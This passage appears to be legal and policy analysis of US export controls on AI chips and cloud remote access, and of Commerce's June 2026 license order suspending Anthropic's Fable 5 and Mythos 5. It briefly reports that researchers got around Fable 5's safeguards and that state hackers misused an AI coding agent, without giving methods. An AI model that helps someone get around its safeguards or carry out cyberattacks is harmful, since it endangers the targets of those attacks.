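Commerce did not discuss this option in its announcement. It said the diffusion rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those criticisms apply most clearly to the chip quotas, and Commerce gave no separate reason for abandoning the control on weights.

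### Eighteen months on the books

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule while its formal rescission was pending, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A developer that sent controlled weights abroad without a license or an exception would still have violated the regulations, but the government had promised not to act on the violation.

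For chips, the main difficulty was working out which license requirements the government had suspended. Before 2025, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. After the diffusion rule, the same paragraph of the EAR contained both this requirement and the new worldwide one, so exporters were unsure whether the suspension applied to both.

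BIS answered in June 2026 that it did not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the older requirement still applied to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau anywhere outside the United States. The promise not to enforce covered only sales that involved no such company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that BIS also said genuine data center operators otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

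No older control on weights existed, so from May 2025 a US developer that wanted to send weights abroad had in practice to consider only the catch-all clauses and the restrictions on particular recipients.

### The May 2025 policy statement

With its announcement, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement created no new license requirement. It explained how the catch-all clauses on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, together with the clause on support by US persons, could apply to a company that trains models for someone else. It described three situations in which a license might be necessary:

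- A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- A provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training, which can count as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay where they are.
- A US person provides support or performs a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

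In all three, the license requirement depends on whether the party knows the model will serve a weapons program or a military-intelligence body. Suppose a data center in Malaysia trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer. An American company that supplies the chips needs no license under these clauses if it has no reason to suspect another use. The company does need a license if it knows the customer is building a model to analyze satellite images for Chinese military intelligence.

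According to Mondaq, BIS considered it a red flag if a supplier's advanced chips or services would be used to train a model for any company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. In the first case, a supplier to the Malaysian data center would therefore have had to ask about the retailer's plans and resolve any doubts before going ahead. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List if, for such customers, they trained models that could support the prohibited uses.

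In separate guidance on diversion, BIS advised suppliers to check who owned a customer, when it was founded, and whether its site had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered. BIS suggested particular scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts. If each Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run roughly 7,000 of them.

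These checks can expose a shell company or a warehouse falsely presented as a data center, but they reveal much less about what a model is for. A general-purpose model can write advertisements and summarize intercepted messages, and its developer may not decide who will use it until long after training ends. By then, the supplier has delivered the chips and the cloud provider has sold the computing time.

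### H200 chips and remote users

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. Exporters still needed a license, but officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of starting with a presumption of denial.

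To qualify, the exporter could not ship more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales could not divert manufacturing capacity from American orders. The chips also had to pass testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

One condition in the rule's Federal Register text required the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and "prevent unauthorized remote access to unauthorized parties," which included parties that the end-use clauses restricted. A Chinese cloud company might receive H200s for its commercial customers but have to stop a weapons institute from renting time on them. BIS would have to rely on the company for most of the evidence that it was complying.

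The condition applied only to companies that received chips under this policy. It did nothing about Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries.

### Renting what a company cannot buy

As the United States tightened its chip controls, data centers in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of advanced chips. National Law Review links these purchases to Chinese demand for rented computing power. A Chinese company could not lawfully import the best chips, but it could apparently send its data to Malaysia or Singapore and train a model there.

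Some of the chips may also have gone on to China, which was already illegal without a license. Megaspeed International, a data center company based in Singapore, was suspected of this and also rented computing power to Chinese companies. In NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce's investigation began in 2024 and the criminal investigation in 2025, and that Nvidia had placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful.

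The case became a political problem in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He returned 11 days later. On 15 November, while he was out of the job, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

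### What the November 2026 rule repealed

The rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors," took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the parts that BIS removed:

- the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips
- ECCN 4E091
- section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights
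- License Exception AIA, which had allowed exports of chips and weights to companies from partner countries
- the license exception for small chip orders
- the special authorization for approved data centers

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States therefore still claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology, but no longer over a model merely because someone trained it on those chips. For example, if a French company trains a large closed-weight model in Finland on such chips, its use of them no longer means that it needs a US license to sell a copy to an Indian bank.

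The law firms mention no new list entry for model weights, and no entry now controls weights based on training compute. An unusual model might still fall under an entry written for something else, for instance if its weights contained technology specific to a controlled weapon. Ordinary commercial weights exported from the United States would probably be EAR99, so apart from the broader embargoes on a few countries, the exporter would need to check only the recipient and the use.

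For chips, BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones. It restored the earlier requirements for countries it considered risky and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the danger of diversion. In those five countries, recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The rule also requires a license for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only approved companies. Commerce could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

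### How section 744.24 works

The new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and related equipment, software and technology if the party knows that the items are going to a data center that serves companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. It applies only if the chips those companies can use have a total computing power, or aggregate TPP, of more than 12 million units.

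The license requirement applies regardless of the customer's purpose, so a Chinese company that rents this much computing power to develop a translation tool triggers it just as one that works for the army does. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

The one exemption for particular software lets a data center provide computing power without a license if it runs only "commercial recommender systems," which choose products or content to show to users, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that can also generate new content does not qualify, so a model that both ranks an online shop's products and writes their descriptions would not meet the definition.

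The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Malaysian data center lawfully bought 2,000 H200s in 2025 and rents 500 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese retailer. Those 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, so the rental needs no license under section 744.24. Then another Chinese company asks for 300 more, which would bring the two customers' total to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats the change in use as an in-country transfer even though no chip moves, so the operator needs a license before it accepts the second customer.

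Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing their chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," which share resources and workloads through physical or digital connections. It is less clear how this applies when a Chinese company rents 700 H200s from each of three unrelated providers. Each provider would be below the threshold unless the customer's own software linked the sites closely enough to count as one. Training a single large model across distant sites is slower and harder, which makes this route less attractive.

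A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States without triggering section 744.24. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have not been exported, and that an in-country transfer means a change within a foreign country. The diffusion rule partly addressed this problem through Red Flag 28, which told cloud providers to ask whether a foreign customer intended to export the model it trained. The repeal of ECCN 4E091 removed the license requirement behind that warning.

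### From 12 million TPP to about 750 chips

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A group of 757 H100s stays just under the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. News reports rounded this to about 750. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, because its main improvement is in memory. National Law Review gives the equivalents for several other chips:

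| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The diffusion rule had allowed a customer more than twice as much computing power each year without a license, unless the customer came from China or another D:5 country.

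With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP comes to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent of that theoretical speed, a company could perform about 10^25 training operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the old threshold for weights. Kimi K3 would have needed about 20 months if it took roughly 1.6 × 10^25 operations, as its likely size suggests. A Chinese developer that stays below 12 million TPP can fine-tune models and train modest ones, but it would struggle to train a competitive large model from scratch before the model's design became outdated.

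Computing power also has a fixed meaning that training compute lacks, because an exporter can look up a chip's TPP and count the chips without knowing how anyone trained a model. Better algorithms will still let developers train stronger models on 758 H100s, just as they let developers do more with 10^26 operations.

### An end-use control with a number in it

Section 744.24 combines features of a list control and a catch-all clause. The equipment must match an entry on the control list, but whether it needs a license depends on what the data center does with it and for whom. The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the service that restricted customers receive, so two identical shipments of chips can be treated differently under the law if the buyers have different customers.

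The threshold gives companies a clearer test than the May 2025 statement, which depended on whether a model would have a military use. However, the exporter usually can't apply the test from its own records, because it knows how many chips it sold but not who rents them.

BIS requires suppliers to obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from D:5 countries or Macau own or control any of them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A supplier normally has to ask questions only if it sees a red flag, but here it has to ask every foreign data center.

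Suppliers must also warn recipients that switching to the restricted use later requires permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also impose the license requirement by notice if it finds an unacceptable risk that particular items will end up in a restricted data center.

The customer checks may have to go a step further. BIS says that a data center can be serving a company in a D:5 country indirectly, through a customer from somewhere else. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble's examples, which include a customer that trains models for such a company and one that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company." (SI stands for "super intelligence," the government's term for AI since September 2026.)

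Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia, trains a model and sells a copy of the weights to a bank in Shanghai. Without section 734.9(l), the sale of the weights probably needs no US license. But if the chip supplier or the data center knew about the sale in advance, BIS could require a license for the chips. The rule can therefore affect who receives a model even though it does not control weights. The preamble does not make clear whether selling API access to the bank would count as "providing" the model.

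### Whether the law covers rented chips

The Export Control Reform Act authorizes Commerce to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. A customer who rents a chip receives no item, so BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim authority over the service itself in the new rule, even when neither the provider nor the customer is American. The firm considers it unclear whether the Act supports every part of the rule.

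BIS can reply that it controls chips, which are subject to its jurisdiction wherever they are, and that export law has long depended on how people use such items. It describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls." The Act also defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, which supports BIS's position in the case of the Malaysian data center.

This argument seems strong for new sales. If BIS can require a license for pumps because the buyer will use them in a chemical weapons plant, it can probably require one for chips because the buyer will serve a particular group of customers. The argument is weaker for operators that already have the chips. An operator that accepts a Chinese customer still owns the chips and keeps running them for paying clients. It is hard to say whether this is a new end use or just a new client. If it is just a new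 client, BIS is using an end-use control to regulate a cloud service.

The rule is least clear about data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. Those that provide "significant" computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions." WilmerHale observes that BIS does not define "significant" or identify the prohibition that the license would lift, although BIS presumably meant the threshold of 12 million TPP.

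BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to such access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill, but it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months when the November rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

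Opponents of the rule can argue that nobody would have needed the bill if BIS already had the authority. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because an agency may ask for a clearer law to avoid litigation, and a bill that has not passed doesn't change what the existing law means.

Other lawmakers shared Lawler's view of the existing controls. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. They argued that the rules restricted chip sales but did not adequately address chip rentals, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

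### The claim about past sales

BIS also said in the preamble that an older rule had covered some rented chips since October 2023. That rule, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a license to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's example in the posted text is a cloud provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere, which would receive the chips itself.

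According to the preamble, the rule "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS says the rule also covers chips sent on behalf of a Chinese company that bought them through someone else, or that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

The word "for" is broad enough to allow this reading, since a company can build a data center for a tenant as well as for an owner. But the text did not mention remote users or a 50 percent limit. National Law Review notes that many companies had understood renting to be lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable." A company that relied on the earlier cloud guidance would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice of the requirement. It would still have to decide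 whether to report a sale it believed was legal.

The 50 percent test and the new threshold can produce different results. A data center with 600 H200s would be below 12 million TPP even if a Chinese company rented all of them, but under BIS's reading, whoever exported the chips for that purpose needed a license. A data center with 10,000 H200s that rents 1,000 to Chinese companies passes the 50 percent test but exceeds the threshold in section 744.24.

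### Responses up to December 2026

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would protect its interests. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, also accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. China objects partly on jurisdictional grounds, since the rule can apply to a contract between a Malaysian data center and a Chinese customer that involves no American company.

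Trump acknowledged that the Treasury and Commerce disagreed over restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reports. Trump also defended sales of less advanced chips, saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

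Nvidia had begun warning customers that restrictions on remote access could expose them and Nvidia to legal risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia required its partners to provide 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join a system for tracking its chips. Meeting the 51 percent requirement would keep a partner within BIS's reading of the older rule, but a large data center that met it could still need a license under section 744.24.

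Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other export control bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act deals with chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act with the tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act with sales of chip-making equipment. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three. BIS is accepting comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for data centers that already serve Chinese companies.

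## The June 2026 license order for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, five months before it repealed the control on weights, Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without using the control list. It sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that particular transactions need a license, and within hours the company shut both models off for every customer. Commerce withdrew the license requirement after 18 days, but lawyers still disagree about whether Commerce had the authority to impose it.

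### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 refused fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for using such models in cyber defense.

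A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which scores should bring a model into the program. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the test was almost certainly unfinished when Commerce acted ten days later.

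The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

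The EAR count anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, with a few exceptions. The order therefore applied to a Canadian in Toronto and to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to say it might collect citizenship and nationality data, which could allow a narrower shutdown next time.

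### The release of the two models

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. According to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The public had to wait longer for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, because Commerce based its decision on which users it trusted rather than on which product was safer.

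A third letter, on 30 June, ended the license requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision partly on commitments from Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and report security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on release protocols for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

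Anthropic said on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. It said it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still working with the government to extend access to other American and international partners in Glasswing. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public. Published accounts disagree about whether lifting the controls released the model. National Law Review wrote in July that it "remains limited to approved U.S. institutions," while Baran describes a complete withdrawal of the controls. Both are right, because ending the license requirement did not give everyone access.

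| Period | License needed for foreign persons? | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Yes, for both models | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at approved organizations | None | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | No | General public | Approved US organizations, with more partners under discussion |

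Commerce never publicly granted a license during the episode. It used the license requirement to negotiate, then removed it in return for promises that covered much more than exports. Anthropic also offered to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

### Whether a model is an item

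Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries. Either ground can support the order only if the models are something Commerce can control and giving people access to them counts as an export.

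The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. The law firm Mayer Brown says in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996.

The distinction hardly matters for a copy of the model. Weights and the code that runs them make up a complete working model, so a hard drive containing Fable 5 must hold an item of some kind. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. If Anthropic or a cloud partner had wanted to put a copy in a foreign data center, Commerce would have had a strong claim to require a license, provided one of its two grounds applied.

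Classifying the model is harder. To count as technology, it must be information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. Software seems an easier fit, but people run software as object code, which the rule on deemed exports excludes. Commerce could then control copies sent abroad but not access by foreign engineers in California, which would undermine the part of the order that applied inside the United States.

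Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exemption for published software, since Fable 5 was so widely available. That argument looks weak. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could download them and pass them on, and nobody outside Anthropic could do that with Fable 5.

### Whether a query exports anything

An API customer receives no part of the model, and BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

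A deemed export requires a "release," and BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because such access reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code. *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) concludes that there was no export for section 744.22 to restrict.

Commerce could answer that enough queries transfer the technology, because a competitor can distill a model from its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this, but few customers do. Harvard Law Review adds that the EAR don't treat giving a foreign employee object code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can often work backward from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility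 of reverse engineering.

Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The EAR can cover information needed to develop or use controlled cyberattack tools. If a model writes such information for a user abroad, the answer may be an export of technology. This avoids the problem with access, because the answer does cross the border.

However, the argument covers only dangerous answers. It would not justify stopping a Canadian law firm from using the models to summarize a contract unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. The government and Anthropic disagreed on that point. Harvard Law Review also observes that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help develop.

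Section 744.6, which covers support by US persons, does not require an export, so using it would have avoided the question of whether one occurred. Mayer Brown does not list it among the grounds in the letter, and it could not have supported an order against all foreign customers.

### From a few countries to every foreign person

Section 744.22 applies only to military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict access by users as varied as a Danish hospital and a Brazilian student. The Harvard Law Review notes that he did not say which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made possible.

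The best defense of the order is that the section covers diversion as well as direct sales. An intelligence agency that wants to use an American model won't register under its own name, but it can open accounts in third countries or work through a front company. A developer that cannot tell a Canadian from an American is unlikely to recognize a Chinese intelligence officer using an address in Singapore. Mayer Brown says that the models' reported offensive abilities give the risk of diversion a factual basis, and suspected Chinese state hackers had already used Anthropic's coding agent in the attacks that the company disclosed in November 2025.

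If a general risk of diversion is enough to require a license, though, the list of countries in section 744.22 limits very little. Officials could say that someone might pass almost any valuable software to Chinese intelligence, and then require a license for it worldwide. The order also matched the risk only loosely, because Americans in the United States needed no license even though they could pass a model's answers to a foreign agency as easily as a foreigner could. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person, whatever the country or end use, "without precedent."

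A narrower order could have covered customers in the listed countries and required Anthropic to investigate suspicious accounts elsewhere. That order would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have done less to contain an immediate danger if Commerce was right that the safeguards could not be trusted.

### Whether Commerce followed the procedure

The statutory ground has no list of countries, so it could more easily support a worldwide order. It also expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required as an interim control, which helps the government. But the interim controls are for emerging technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice.

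On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it had bypassed it. They requested answers to the 12 questions in their letter by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

At a House hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. He contrasted "is-informed" letters with export license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026).

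Kessler's answer works for section 744.22, which lets BIS give notice without a formal vote by other departments. It does not settle the matter under the statute, which uses the interagency process to decide what counts as an emerging technology. Congress generally exempted BIS from having to invite public comment on its rules, but that exemption does not obviously remove a specific requirement in the same Act. It is also doubtful that Congress meant "technology" to cover two products from one company but not their competitors.

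Neither legal ground therefore fully supports the order. Section 744.22 allowed Commerce to act without the statutory process, but only because of a risk involving certain countries. The wider control available under the statute required the technology to have gone through that process. Lutnick could cite both, but the conditions of each would still apply, and neither makes a query an export. The order was probably sound for copies of the weights going to military intelligence in the listed countries, and much weaker for ordinary API customers in allied countries.

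### The case for a letter

The order makes most sense as an emergency measure. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and anyone with an account could try to get around its safeguards. Even a rule that skipped public comment would have taken BIS weeks or months to write. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, and because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, the company could cut off all access the same evening.

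The administration official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down while the government strengthened its own systems, which the official thought might take a few weeks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5.

Because Commerce acted by letter, it also did not have to define what makes a model dangerous. A compute threshold could not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, since the same training produced both, and the government's test of cyber abilities was not ready. Officials could look at one product, its safeguards and its users, and then release it to some users before others, as they did on 26 June.

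Secrecy is another advantage in principle, because attackers might have learned from a public rule where to look. It helped less here because Anthropic published its understanding of the government's concern within hours, and Bloomberg published the letter itself four days later. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, so the secrecy had kept details from the company that had to fix the problem.

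Anthropic also disputed that there was an emergency. It argued that other publicly available models could do what the reported bypass allowed, and that withdrawing models over such narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, Commerce's testing center, was responsible for this work. Commerce has not published an evaluation that would show who was right. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both its original and its improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

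According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Organizations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, and they lost access along with everyone else. Whether two weeks without the model helped attackers or defenders more depends on how many attackers could have used it, which nobody outside the government can judge.

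### Objections to government by letter

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how Commerce had done so and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein, who thought the authority for the order was at least plausible, also wanted Congress to set standards if the government was going to decide when models could be available.

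The House letter of 18 June came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Other developers trying to avoid a similar order would have needed the same information.

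The order raised suspicion because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was deliberately targeting Anthropic.

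A less sinister explanation is that OpenAI was more cooperative than Anthropic. The administration says Anthropic had refused to pause. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. If that explains the difference in treatment, officials were judging the companies partly by their cooperation and not just by what their models could do.

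Members of both parties returned to the subject at the July hearing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, was concerned about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the June restrictions as a step toward government-wide standards.

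At the same hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer take part in a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Developers can still decline the review, but after the letter they have reason to think that Commerce may restrict their product if they do.

### Allied governments

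Unlike the diffusion rule, the June order made no exception for allies. It formally treated a French bank the same as a Russian one. It also covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

French President Emmanuel Macron raised the issue at the G7 summit in Évian that month, at a lunch attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. National Law Review quotes him warning of a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch." He said this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that built on their products.

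The partial release on 26 June did little for allies, since the organizations that got Mythos 5 back were American. Axios reports that losing the models had hurt allied countries' cyber capabilities. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reports anger among Europeans even after Commerce lifted the controls.

Governments and companies abroad have few ways to protect themselves. The United States and China account for roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review, so most buyers who leave American models would move to Chinese ones. Chinese open-weight models have the advantage that nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to accept inferior alternatives and other countries to develop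 better ones, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites.

In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Customers therefore had alternatives, but this share isn't evidence that the order drove them away, because Chinese models were already cheap and popular. An interruption of less than three weeks may matter more to governments choosing suppliers for the next decade than to customers who could wait.

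### After the controls were lifted

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to strike down the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

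Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials," which American law protects from some economic sanctions. That protection comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and neither of the two grounds that Mayer Brown identifies in the letter depends on that statute. Legion's stronger argument is that remote access is not an export. A court may never decide that question, because Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued. Legion could reply that the dispute is not over because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

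Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026 and which was still in the Senate in November. The Congressional Research Service set out several other options in a July report on the government's disputes with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

No similar order against another model has become public. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because Commerce does not publish its letters and the public learned of this one from Anthropic. National Law Review mentions reports that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve certain customers, which would have a similar effect without a license requirement. OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

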